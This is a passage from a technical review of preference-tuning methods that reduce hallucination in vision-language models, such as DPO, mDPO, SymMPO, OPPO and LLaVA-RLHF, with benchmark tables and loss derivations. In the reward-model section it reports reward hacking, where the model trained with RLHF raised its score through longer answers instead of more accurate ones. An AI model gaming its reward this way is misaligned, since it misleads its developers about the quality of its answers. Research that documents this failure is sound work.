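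Another way to reach unlikely answers is to update the reference model in stages. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,000 easy training pairs, then 9,000 medium ones, then 7,000 hard ones. After each stage, the current model becomes the reference, which resets the drift penalty to zero. Li, Yan and colleagues report up to 62.9% less hallucination, but they also changed the loss and the images, so the contribution of the resets is unclear. Resetting also removes the protection a fixed reference gives against drifting far from the original model.

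### Provoking natural errors with other images

Like POVID, *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) creates the errors itself, but it shows a model the wrong photograph to try to make them more natural.

An advanced model writes the preferred answer, for example "A knife lies beside a white plate", then masks the objects, attributes and relations to give "A ___ lies beside a ___ plate." A search uses vectors from the vision encoder of the model in training to find the training images most similar to the original. A model then fills the gaps based on one of these images. If that image shows a fork and a blue plate, the result is "A fork lies beside a blue plate", which describes a plausible scene but not the original one.

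The new text becomes the rejected answer if its similarity to the preferred one is below 0.95. Otherwise the procedure tries the next image. Because this check compares only the texts, it can accept a harmless rewording and discard a long description that differs by a single wrong word, although such small errors make especially useful pairs. The paper is also inconsistent about which model fills the gaps. In the main text it is the model prone to hallucination, but the algorithm uses the advanced model, whose errors may be less typical of the model in training.

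RE-ALIGN's gains were small. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score from 88.14 to 88.65 on random questions and from 85.10 to 85.16 on adversarial ones. If these scores are accuracies, the second gain is about two questions out of 3,000. In the same comparison, the CSR model scored slightly below the untuned model on all three question sets. On HallusionBench, RE-ALIGN raised LLaVA's overall score from 46.3 to 47.6. RE-ALIGN also adds a loss term that compares the two images, so these gains may not come from the pairs alone.

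*HII-DPO* (2026) also uses images chosen to induce hallucination, but it takes both answers from the model being trained, so the pairs are on-policy. It isolates the error by keeping pairs that begin with identical text and then differ in one sentence, where one version is accurate and the other names an object that isn't in the image.

### How judges fail

A judge can miss the same errors as the model. CSR scores answers with CLIP, and LLaVA's encoder also comes from CLIP. If CLIP represents a fork and a spoon in nearly the same way, the score can't correct a model that confuses them. A model that judges its own answers has the same problem with any error it can't detect. *HII-DPO* uses a separate object detector, GroundingDINO, but it only checks objects. If the detector misses a small fork, the procedure rejects a true sentence that mentions it.

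A judge that relies on image annotations can flag a correct detail as a hallucination because the annotators left it out. Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts on sentences from image descriptions. When GPT-4 had only the Visual Genome annotations, 88.8% of the sentences it called hallucinated really were. The figure rose to 97.8% when people added more facts about each image. HA-DPO's training data relied on the annotations alone, so roughly one in nine of GPT-4's corrections may have changed a sentence that was already right.

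Many judges are also too suspicious. Xiao and colleagues tested three on segments of text that people had labelled by hand:

| Judge | Flagged segments that were wrong | Wrong segments that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 59.7% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 55.5% | 100% |
| Their trained detector | 87.8% | 88.8% |

These figures and the reported accuracies imply that GPT-4V flagged more than three quarters of the correct segments and LLaVA flagged more than nine tenths. If a rewriter then deletes everything the judge flags, the preferred answers lose true details and the model learns to say less.

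LLaVA-1.6-34B is another name for LLaVA-NeXT 34B, the judge that worked well in RLAIF-V. The task explains much of the difference. In RLAIF-V, the judge checks one claim at a time and its verdicts are used only to compare two answers by the same model, so a general tendency to say "no" affects both answers and partly cancels out. Correcting an answer requires each verdict to be right. Prompts matter too, since Xu and colleagues found in a manual check that GPT-4V's detection and correction were 93.5% accurate.

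Even an accurate judge favors answers that say less if it counts only errors. If developers have a list of what the image contains, they can subtract points for omissions. They can also compare only answers that name a similar number of objects.

Finally, agreement on which of two answers is better is weak evidence that the preferred one is correct. Caption A was rightly preferred, although it said that a glass of water held wine. Errors that both answers share also go largely uncorrected, which Yang and colleagues say is why RLAIF-V needs so much data. The published checks of agreement can also be small. Li, Xie and colleagues report 83.1% agreement between GPT-4V and people, but on only 100 comparisons, so the uncertainty is about seven points either way. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) adds a second round of judging and repair to the released HSA-DPO pairs before training. A simpler precaution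 is to have a person compare a sample of the preferred answers with the images and count the remaining errors.

### Choosing a source of pairs

For models like LLaVA-1.5, the evidence best supports checking the model's own answers claim by claim. If the model never produces the right answer across many samples, the judge has no correct answer to select, and the developer needs corrections from outside the model. Fine-tuning on those corrections first then seems worthwhile, provided the developer monitors coverage.

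| Source of pairs | Cost | Accuracy of labels | Closeness to the model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | About 30 cents a pair | Probably the highest | High for the rejected answer if the model wrote it, lower for the correction | The model learns the editor's style |
| Planted or provoked errors (POVID, RE-ALIGN) | Calls to a strong model for every pair | Not measured | Usually low | The model would not make these errors |
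| GPT-4 corrections with both sides rewritten (HA-DPO) | Annotated images and several GPT-4 calls | About 89% of flagged sentences are wrong | Low | Neither answer resembles the model's own |
| Many models' answers ranked by GPT-4V (Silkie) | A GPT-4V rating for every answer | 83% agreement with people | Low | Helpfulness or style outweighs accuracy |
| Trained detector and rewriter (HSA-DPO) | About 4 cents a pair | 88% of flagged segments are wrong | High for the rejected answer, lower for the rewrite | Rewriting removes true details |
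| Own answers, judged claim by claim (RLAIF-V) | 48 hours on eight A100s for 16,000 instructions | 97% agreement with people on the order | High | Errors in both answers survive |
| Own answers, scored with CLIP (CSR) | Low, with no large judge | Not measured | High | The score shares the encoder's blind spots |
| GPT-4V corrections after fine-tuning on them (OPA-DPO) | GPT-4V calls for 4,800 answers and an extra training stage | Not measured | High after fine-tuning | The model names fewer objects |

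## Making the training depend on the image

Wang and colleagues tuned Bunny, the three-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie data, then repeated the run with all images removed from the pairs. On MMHal-Bench, the version tuned without images scored about as well as the version tuned with them, or slightly better.

This undercuts the claim that preference tuning by itself repairs modality alignment. If tuning worked by teaching the model to use the image, removing the images should have eliminated the benefit. A better hallucination score after tuning is therefore not evidence that the model relies more on the image.

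The experiment covers only one small model and 96 questions. Ordinary DPO raised the MMHal-Bench score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little improvement that could have depended on the images. Training without images on data that strongly reduce hallucination, such as the RLAIF-V pairs, would be more informative.

### Why the loss can fall without the image

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference between two answers into a part that comes from the text and a part that the image adds. Let g(y) be the gain in an answer's log-probability when the model sees the image m as well as the question q:

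g(y) = ln π(y | m, q) − ln π(y | q)

The log odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one are then

ln π(y⁺ | m, q) − ln π(y⁻ | m, q) = [ln π(y⁺ | q) − ln π(y⁻ | q)] + [g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)]

The first bracket is the preference from text alone, and the second is what the image adds. DPO's loss depends only on how much their sum changes.

In the earlier worked example, the log odds of "a knife and a plate" against "a knife and a fork" were −2 under the reference model. Suppose the text contributed −3 and the image +1. Training raised the log odds to 1.5, which brought the loss down to 0.533. It could have done so in two ways:

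| | Text part | Image part | Log odds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0.693 |
| The model learns from the wording | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.533 |
| The model learns to use the image | −3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.533 |

In the second row, the model has become more likely to write "plate" after "a knife and a" whatever the photograph shows, even when there is a fork in it. The loss is the same for both outcomes.

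A model can learn a lot from patterns in wording across thousands of pairs. Twelve models of different quality wrote the Silkie answers, each in its own style, so style alone predicts many of GPT-4V's ratings. Some patterns even concern accuracy. If rejected answers often mention things that typically appear with an object, a model can hallucinate less by avoiding such mentions in general. Lee's test of POVID fits this explanation, since the tuned model penalised invented objects even more when scored with an unrelated photograph.

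### A second comparison, between two images

mDPO, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a comparison in which only the image varies. The answer is the preferred one both times. The first image is the original, m, and the second is a damaged copy, m′:

image loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺ | m, q) ÷ π_ref(y⁺ | m, q)) − β ln(π(y⁺ | m′, q) ÷ π_ref(y⁺ | m′, q)))

If training makes "a knife and a plate" more likely by the same factor under both images, the two terms cancel and this loss stays at 0.693, so the model can't lower it by learning from wording alone. The loss falls only when the answer's probability grows by a larger factor with the good image than with the damaged one.

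The model could meet that demand by making the answer less likely under the damaged image and leaving the original alone. The anchor on the preferred answer, which discourages any fall below its reference probability, matters for this reason too. The full loss is a plain sum:

mDPO loss = DPO loss + image loss + anchor loss

The damage comes from a random crop of "less than 20%" of the image, though it is unclear from the paper whether the crop keeps or removes that share. The choice of damaged image affects how often the model invents objects. With this crop, 27.0% of Bunny's descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 33.7% for a crop of 20–50%, 32.3% for standard image augmentations, and 40.7% for a randomly chosen other image. A random image fits the answer so poorly that the model can pass the comparison without using much detail from either picture.

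Wang and colleagues trained both models on the same 10,000 pairs, with these results:

| | Bunny, untuned | DPO | mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, untuned | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench: score | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 | 2.19 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object (%) | 43.0 | 44.3 | 27.0 | 54.7 | 49.0 | 35.7 |
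| AMBER: answers with a hallucination (%) | 64.9 | 58.9 | 37.7 | 34.7 | 34.5 | 24.5 |
| AMBER: object coverage (%) | 75.6 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 51.8 | 55.1 | 52.4 |

Plain DPO raised LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 0.57 to 0.65, or about eight more wrong answers out of 96. mDPO lowered the rate to 0.54, only about three fewer wrong answers than before any tuning. mDPO's AMBER result for LLaVA is more convincing, because hallucination fell by ten points without any loss of coverage.

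Bunny's larger improvement came with a drop in coverage from 75.6% to 67.4%, so the model stopped naming about one in nine of the objects it used to name. Wang and colleagues call the loss minor given the gain in quality.

The eight question types in MMHal-Bench show where Bunny improved. On questions with a false premise, such as a question about an object that is not there, its score rose from 0.83 to 1.50 with DPO and to 4.17 with mDPO. On questions about attributes such as colour, its score fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and to 3.08 with mDPO. With 12 questions of each type, only the rise on false-premise questions is large enough to mean much. It suggests that the image comparison mainly taught Bunny to check whether the thing it was asked about was there.

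Training can achieve similar results without comparing images. RLAIF-V, whose loss compares only answers, reduced LLaVA's hallucination rate on AMBER by more than mDPO did, with little loss of coverage. When the answers share a style but differ in accuracy, the model is less able to tell them apart by wording alone.

### The term that does not cancel

The image loss looks like DPO with images in place of answers, but it does not follow from DPO's derivation. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, trace the problem to Z(m, q), the normalizing term that cancels in ordinary DPO because both answers share an image and a question. With one answer and two images, it stays:

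r(m, q, y⁺) − r(m′, q, y⁺) = β ln(π(y⁺ | m, q) ÷ π_ref(y⁺ | m, q)) − β ln(π(y⁺ | m′, q) ÷ π_ref(y⁺ | m′, q)) + c

c = β ln Z(m, q) − β ln Z(m′, q)

mDPO sets c, which nobody can compute, to zero for every pair.

The omission changes the size of each update but not its direction. Let u be the part of the difference that mDPO keeps and c the part it omits. The full formula scales each pair's update by σ(−(u + c)), while mDPO scales it by σ(−u). At the start of training u is 0, so mDPO scales every update by 0.5. The full formula would use 0.12 for a pair with c = 2 and 0.88 for a pair with c = −2. Liu, Song and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns too much from some images and too little from others.

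This objection has a partial answer, because DPO's reward is fixed only up to an amount that depends on the input. Adding the same bonus to every answer about one photograph changes neither the ideal model nor any choice between those answers. The right bonus makes Z equal to 1 for every input, so c is zero. But mDPO still lacks a reason to think that rewards on this scale are comparable across images, because the preference data record only choices between answers.

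*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* tried to measure how much the uncancelled term hurts performance in practice. Training with comparisons between images gave a lower average benchmark score than DPO, which compares answers, by 1.97 points on one dataset and 0.56 on another. But the two losses also teach different things, so the uncancelled term may not explain the whole gap.

### Giving each image its own answer

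SymMPO, the method of Liu, Song and colleagues, keeps two images but compares answers. For each photograph m, it finds the most similar other photograph m′ in the dataset by comparing CLIP vectors. Each has its own correct answer to the same question, y for m and y′ for m′. Writing h(m, y) for β ln(π(y | m, q) ÷ π_ref(y | m, q)), the main new loss is

pair loss = −ln σ(h(m, y) − h(m, y′)) − ln σ(h(m′, y′) − h(m′, y))

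Both terms inside each bracket share an image, so Z cancels. The formula is simply DPO on two mirrored pairs.

Suppose m shows a knife and a plate, and m′ a knife and a fork. "A knife and a plate" is the preferred answer for m and the rejected one for m′. If training favours "plate" over "fork" by the same amount under both images, one bracket equals u and the other −u. The loss is lowest at u = 0, where it equals 2 × 0.693 = 1.386, its value before training. At u = 1 it rises to 1.63, so a model can reduce the loss only by responding differently to the two images.

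The full objective also contains the ordinary DPO loss, an anchor for both correct answers, and a small penalty when the two margins differ in size. The training set has 21,400 image–question pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote a detailed caption for each image, and DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, checked the answers from the model being trained against the caption. It then rewrote the matching claims into a preferred answer and the rest into a rejected one.

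Liu, Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same data and settings:

| | Untuned | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench: accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate (%) | 56.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| AMBER: yes/no accuracy (%) | 71.8 | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object (%) | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

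Both image-based methods clearly beat plain DPO on AMBER's yes/no questions, and the same is true for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. SymMPO's lead over mDPO is smaller, and on MMHal-Bench it is seven questions.

Plain DPO did best on detailed descriptions. Liu, Song and colleagues suspect the training captions are the reason, since they cover objects and the overall scene better than fine detail. A true detail that the caption omits can end up in the rejected answer. The paper doesn't report object coverage, so DPO's advantage might also come from shorter descriptions.

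Removing the mirrored comparison raised the MMHal-Bench rate to 50.0% but made invented objects in descriptions slightly rarer, at 18.1%. Removing the anchor raised the MMHal-Bench rate more, to 59.4%.

Restoring the cancellation has so far made little difference on other models. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* compared mDPO with a version of SymMPO that omits the ordinary DPO term, using two newer models and two datasets. Each method scored higher in two of the four comparisons, and their average scores differed by at most 0.2 points. The theoretical objection is algebraically correct, but these results give no reason to think the missing cancellation held mDPO back.

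### Changing the part of the image that matters

Most work from 2026 is about how to choose the images rather than the derivation. A random crop may remove an empty patch of tablecloth and leave the plate intact. The answer is then equally correct for both images, so the comparison teaches the model to react to cropping.

Feng and colleagues identify two ways in which a model can be insensitive to images. The first is that its preference for the right answer hardly changes when key content is removed from the image, which their method counters by comparing images. The second is that the image does not lead the model to favour the right answer over the wrong one even when everything is visible, as when a model calls a screwdriver a toilet brush. Their method counters this by comparing answers.

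To find a damaged image that has lost something important, the method creates 30 versions of the picture, each with a random 9% hidden, and keeps the one whose CLIP vector is least similar to the original's. Like CSR's score, this choice inherits CLIP's blind spots.

Their final loss drops the reference model. With s(m, y) as the average log-probability per token,

loss = max(0, 1.5 − [s(m, y⁺) − s(m, y⁻)]) + 0.2 × max(0, 4.5 − [s(m, y⁺) − s(m′, y⁺)])

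Each term stops affecting training once its margin reaches the target. The second target, a difference of 4.5, is very high: the tokens of the correct answer would have to be about 90 times as likely, on average, with the full image as with 9% of it hidden. Words like "a" and "and" barely depend on the picture, so in practice the second term will keep affecting training on nearly every pair.

Feng and colleagues used preference pairs from the RLAIF-V data and tested only LLaVA-1.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, hallucination on AMBER fell from 36.4% to 10.3% and coverage fell from 51.0% to 46.7%. They describe the resulting strategy as slightly conservative and say it may overlook ambiguous details. Other ways of damaging the image worked nearly as well, with hallucination at 11.3% for random crops and 12.3% for completely black images. Finding the important region therefore accounts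 for a small part of the improvement.

The ablation results are consistent with this. Training with both comparisons gave a hallucination rate of 0.36 on MMHal-Bench. Training with only one gave 0.38 for one comparison and 0.45 for the other, but the paper's labels don't make clear which comparison produced which rate.

OPPO, the method in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, is based on the observation that models often attend to the right region of an image and still answer wrongly. When the team enlarged the regions that LLaVA-1.5 attended to, the model's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 49.3% to 58.1%. They conclude that the model gives too little weight to evidence it has already found. But enlarging a region also gives the encoder more pixels, so the same improvement would appear if the model's problem were poor perception of detail, especially on small text.

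OPPO turns this into a ranking of three images: one with the relevant region enlarged, the original, and a noisy copy. With R(v) as the log ratio of the preferred answer under image v, the loss is

evidence loss = −ln σ(β₁ × [R(enlarged) − R(original)]) − ln σ(β₂ × [R(original) − R(noisy)])

The correct answer should become more probable as the evidence gets clearer. The formula leaves out the normalizing terms, as mDPO does. OPPO adds this formula to the ordinary DPO loss, along with terms that give extra weight to the words that differ between the two answers and limit drift at each token.

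*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* goes furthest in isolating the relevant detail, by editing it in the original image. One model plans a small change, such as replacing the plate with a fork. An image editor makes the change, and the first model checks the result. In the answer, only the words describing the edited detail change. About 91% of the attempts succeeded, which gave 19,453 mirrored pairs. Edited images scored 94.7 for CLIP similarity to their originals, compared with 72.9 for images generated from captions. Such generated images often differ from the originals in style or background, and a model can learn to tell them apart by that alone.

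The same paper puts both images into a single input and adds an instruction to answer about the first or the second. Both answers share the entire input, so Z cancels, and the model can compare the two images directly. Because users normally supply one image, training also includes single-image pairs. An extra term moves the single-image preferences towards the two-image preferences when the two-image ones are right and more confident.

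### Captions and sound as context

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, apply a similar idea to text that accompanies the image. Their training inputs contain a photograph, a question and an accurate caption. They measure how much the caption strengthens the preference for the right answer:

contextual preference gain = margin with the caption − margin without it

The margin is DPO's usual one, so Z cancels within each margin. After ordinary DPO, the gain was close to zero on most examples, and models with a higher gain hallucinated less. C2-DPO therefore adds −ln σ(gain) to the loss. It also applies DPO to the input without the caption, because otherwise the model could increase the gain by doing worse on that input.

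Adding captions to the training input reduced invented objects far more than the new loss did. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, 27.4% of descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object after DPO without captions, 5.9% after DPO with captions and 4.8% after C2-DPO. The difference between the last two is about three descriptions out of 300. The method also doesn't establish that the model uses the image more, since a model can raise the gain by reading the caption. The model's accuracy on HallusionBench hardly changed, from 46.9% before tuning to 47.0% after.

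Models that also process sound can fail in a similar way, for example by reporting a bark because a silent video shows a dog. *OmniDPO* (2025) extends preference tuning to these models with separate preference pairs for each kind of input, and reports fewer hallucinations on two audio-visual benchmarks. MoD-DPO (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026), cited in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026), also targets hallucinations across modalities, using what its title calls "modality decoupled preference optimization".

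### Gains on newer models

The original tests of SymMPO and PEA-DPO used only LLaVA-1.5, and those of mDPO added only Bunny, a small model from 2024. Three of the 2026 studies include newer models. In this table, OPPO's hallucination rate is the average of its rates on MMHal-Bench and AMBER, and the score for edited images is an average over five benchmarks.

| Method | Model | Measure | Untuned | DPO | mDPO | New method |
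|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Hallucination rate (%) | 45.2 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 32.8 |
| OPPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hallucination rate (%) | 24.3 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 22.3 |
| Two images in one input, edited pairs | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | Average score | 59.1 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| Two images in one input, edited pairs | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Average score | 62.5 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
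| C2-DPO | Qwen2-VL-2B | AMBER hallucination rate (%) | 35.5 | 39.9 | – | 16.1 |

Qwen2.5-VL, from early 2025, is the most recent model here, and it gained the least. OPPO lowered its average hallucination rate by two points, compared with more than 16 for LLaVA-1.5, and mDPO lowered it by 0.3. Qwen2.5-VL's coverage rose slightly, from 54.6% to 55.8%, so the small improvement did not come from describing less. On LLaVA-NeXT, however, coverage fell from 61.1% to 58.0%.

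There may be less for this kind of training to correct in newer models. The pairs may also be part of the problem, since many came from the RLAIF-V data, which other models wrote. Qwen2.5-VL might learn more from pairs of its own answers.

On LLaVA-OneVision, most of the benefit came from the data. Ordinary DPO on the edited pairs raised the average score by 3.6 points, and the two-image method added another 0.7. The two-image method had mixed results on relations between objects. It lowered accuracy on AMBER's relation questions from 76.0% to 74.0%, while ordinary DPO raised it to 81.0%. On the relation questions of CRPE, another of the five benchmarks, the two-image method raised accuracy from 65.3% to 72.5%, slightly more than ordinary DPO did (71.5%). Only 828 of the edits concerned relations, which may partly explain the drop on AMBER. All five benchmarks use short-answer questions,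 so the study doesn't show whether either method reduces invented objects in long descriptions.

For Qwen2-VL-2B, most of the reduction in the AMBER rate again came from the captions. DPO with captions had already reduced it to 17.5%. Ko and colleagues don't report coverage for either model.

Two further results in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* are less encouraging. The first comes from KIE-HVQA, a test of reading text in document images. Every form of preference tuning sharply reduced accuracy, from 43.5% to 29.0% with DPO, 27.8% with mDPO and 31.6% with OPPO. The paper attributes this partly to the benchmark's long, complicated prompts, which a model of this size may follow less well after tuning. Comparing images during training did not prevent the drop with mDPO.

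The second concerns what the model learned. The team measured how much tuning widened the gap in log-probability between accurate and hallucinated answers, first with the images and then with the text alone:

| | With the image | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| OPPO | +0.50 | +0.51 |

With OPPO, the gap widened as much without the image as with it, though the paper treats OPPO's slightly smaller text-only figure as a sign of less reliance on language priors. The model could still recognise many hallucinated answers by their wording, even though the loss was designed to reward the use of visual evidence.

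### When the image is the misleading source

Greater reliance on images is not always desirable, since an image can be wrong. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, studied this case with pictures of text. For each question they wanted two passages that supported different false answers. They gave the model one as ordinary text and the other as an image of the page, and kept only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory. Their measure of the balance between the two sources is

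G = 100 × (image rate − text rate) ÷ (image rate + text rate)

The rates are the shares of questions on which the model consistently gave the image's answer or the text's answer. A G of 100 means the model followed only images, and a G of −100 means it followed only text.

They tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on pairs that preferred the true answer and rejected the answer in a misleading image:

| Order of the sources | G before DPO | G after DPO |
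|---|---|---|
| Text, then image | 68.5 | 65.6 |
| Image, then text | −68.9 | −88.1 |

Before tuning, the model mostly followed whichever source came last. When the misleading image came second, the model followed it 5.3 times as often as the text, and DPO reduced this slightly to 4.8 times. When the text came second, the model followed it 5.4 times as often as the image, and DPO raised this to about 16 times, even though the text was also false.

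Supervised fine-tuning did better. In a separate comparison, it reduced the imbalance in both orders, moving G from 73.8 to 52.0 with the image second and from −69.0 to −67.1 with the text second. Its training data included a second dataset, so the comparison between the two methods was not like for like.

These images contained only text, so the results may not carry over to photographs, but the likely mechanism is familiar. The rejected answer in every DPO pair came from the image, so the model could lower its loss by giving images less weight in general, without judging which source was right. Training might prevent this if the image were right and the text wrong in half of the pairs, and the reverse in the other half.

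## Training against a reward instead of fixed pairs

The pairs in a DPO dataset usually stay the same while the model changes. If LLaVA learns not to invent forks but starts inventing spoons, the dataset may contain nothing about spoons. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by having the model write new answers throughout training and scoring each one. RLAIF-V, which collects new pairs in each of its four rounds, lies between the two approaches.

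Scoring fresh answers makes most sense when a program can check them, or when a developer has a few thousand human judgments and wants to apply them to many more questions. It also takes more memory and time than DPO. DPO needs two models in memory, the one in training and its reference. Classic RLHF adds the reward model and a value model, which predicts the reward model's scores. When Sun and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA against a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the value model also had 13 billion parameters. The four models had 40 billion parameters in total, compared with 14 billion for DPO, and the team used LoRA adapters to fit them on one graphics processor. Training also takes longer because the model has to write every training answer.

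### The four stages of LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF, the first multimodal model trained with RLHF. They began with ordinary instruction tuning on 98,000 of LLaVA's conversations and 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets. They held back another 60,000 conversations for the later stages.

Next, the tuned model wrote new answers to the last question in 10,000 of those conversations, and crowdworkers compared them in pairs. Their instructions were to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only if the two were tied. The comparisons cost $3,000, or $5,000 including trial runs. The 28 workers agreed 69% of the time. Half of them made about 278 annotations or fewer, while the most active made 4,006, so one person's judgment had a large influence on the data.

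The third stage trained a reward model on these choices. The model has the same design as LLaVA but outputs a single number r instead of text. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, with r in place of the log ratios.

On comparisons held out from training, the reward model picked the workers' choice 65% of the time. Sun and colleagues consider this close to the 69% agreement between workers, but a perfect judge would match about 81% of the workers' choices if workers make independent mistakes. Under that assumption, 69% agreement means each worker picks the better answer about 81% of the time, because 0.81² + 0.19² is about 0.69. By the same reasoning, the reward model picks the better answer only about 74% of the time.

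In the last stage, the model answered 72,000 questions, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted it after each batch of answers. If an answer scores higher than the value model predicted, PPO makes it more likely, and if it scores lower, less likely. The score includes the drift penalty from the derivation of DPO:

adjusted score = r(m, q, y) − β × ln(π(y | m, q) ÷ π_ref(y | m, q))

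β was 0.1. If an answer has a reward of 1.5 and its log-probability is now 4 higher than under the reference model, its adjusted score is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1.

### A reward model with the same blind spots

The reward model starts from the instruction-tuned LLaVA, so it inherits that model's weaknesses. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. If it doesn't detect that a table has no fork, an invented fork won't lower the answer's score, and will raise it if the model associates forks with good descriptions of tables. Training then makes such answers more common. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises without the answers getting better. The drift penalty slows this but applies equally to good and bad changes.

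The team's ablation shows the effect. All these versions have seven billion parameters and the same instruction tuning:

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model with added facts | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

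Ordinary RLHF improved the general quality score on LLaVA-Bench but not the MMHal-Bench score, even with the larger reward model. Sun and colleagues explain that the model had learned to earn rewards with longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

Their remedy, in the last row, gives the reward model information that the model in training doesn't get. For most questions this is five human captions of the photograph, and for some it is human explanations of the right answer. In the paper's illustration, a model answers "American Fast Food" when shown an unclear restaurant sign. The sign advertises Mexican fast food, according to the caption, so the reward is zero.

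The team also added rewards calculated by fixed rules. A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 0, while an unfinished answer loses 8. The length term is the number of tokens divided by 896, then multiplied by −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning. A 200-token answer loses 2.2 points on a general question and 8.9 on a description, but gains 0.6 on a reasoning question.

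The ablation doesn't test the captions and the penalties separately, so it can't show which of them raised the MMHal-Bench score. Captions can reveal only some errors, because they describe the main contents of a picture. An invented napkin at the edge of the table, for example, wouldn't contradict any of them.

### More helpful, but not clearly more accurate

The published scores before and after reinforcement learning look like this:

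| | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench: score | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| POPE (F1) | 82.7 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |

The MMHal-Bench score rose, but the share of answers containing a hallucination did not fall at either model size. The score also reflects how informative an answer is, which seems to be where the model improved. In a blind comparison of 96 answers, people preferred the 13-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning in 49 cases and the earlier version in 11, with 36 ties. The largest gain on LLaVA-Bench was on complex reasoning, where the length term rewarded longer answers.

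Yu and colleagues later had people check the 13-billion-parameter model's answers. They considered GPT-4 unreliable for this because MMHal-Bench's image descriptions are incomplete.

| | LLaVA | LLaVA-RLHF | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination (%) | 70.8 | 65.6 | 52.1 |
| All 146 test answers: any hallucination (%) | 80.8 | 72.6 | 61.0 |
| Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object (%) | 63.0 | 38.1 | 46.3 |
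| LLaVA-Bench: complex reasoning | 96.3 | 111.4 | 95.2 |

People found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers on MMHal-Bench, while GPT-4 had found them in 57%. LLaVA-1.5, which had no preference tuning, did clearly better on these questions, though LLaVA-RLHF invented objects in fewer of its detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues did not test LLaVA-RLHF as it was just before reinforcement learning, so their figures don't isolate the effect of that training. They describe its short answers as more engaging than those of other models but padded with less reasonable or relevant additions.

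The Houston airport photograph shows that a more helpful answer can be less accurate. The sign in the photograph names only the city. The original LLaVA identified the scene only as an airport, and the instruction-tuned version identified it as "the Houston airport". Only after reinforcement learning did the model name George Bush Intercontinental, and it added that the scene was the baggage claim area. The human reference answer is only "an airport in Houston, Texas".

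The training procedure could easily reward such a guess. A worker who didn't know that Houston has two large airports might see no hallucination in either answer and choose the more specific one. Captions rarely name the building in a photograph, so they would not expose the guess either.

### Scoring objects with a detector

A program can replace the learned reward model when the facts to check are simple enough. CHAIR-DPO, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, does this for objects. The model writes two answers to a prompt from LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning data. The object detector DETR lists the objects in the image, and the program computes the share of object mentions in each answer that are not on that list (CHAIRi). The answer with the lower share is preferred.

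The program discards any pair whose two answers have the same score, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The method then trains with ordinary DPO, so it uses a checkable score but still learns from fixed pairs. The developer could collect new pairs from the tuned model and repeat the process.

With β at 0.2, the share of MSCOCO descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.6% to 14.4%. On AMBER it fell from 35.0% to 14.7%, with some loss of object coverage. The AMBER result is better evidence because the MSCOCO test uses the same measure and the same 80 object types as the training reward. Discarding ties helped on AMBER, where the rate was 17.2% without that step.

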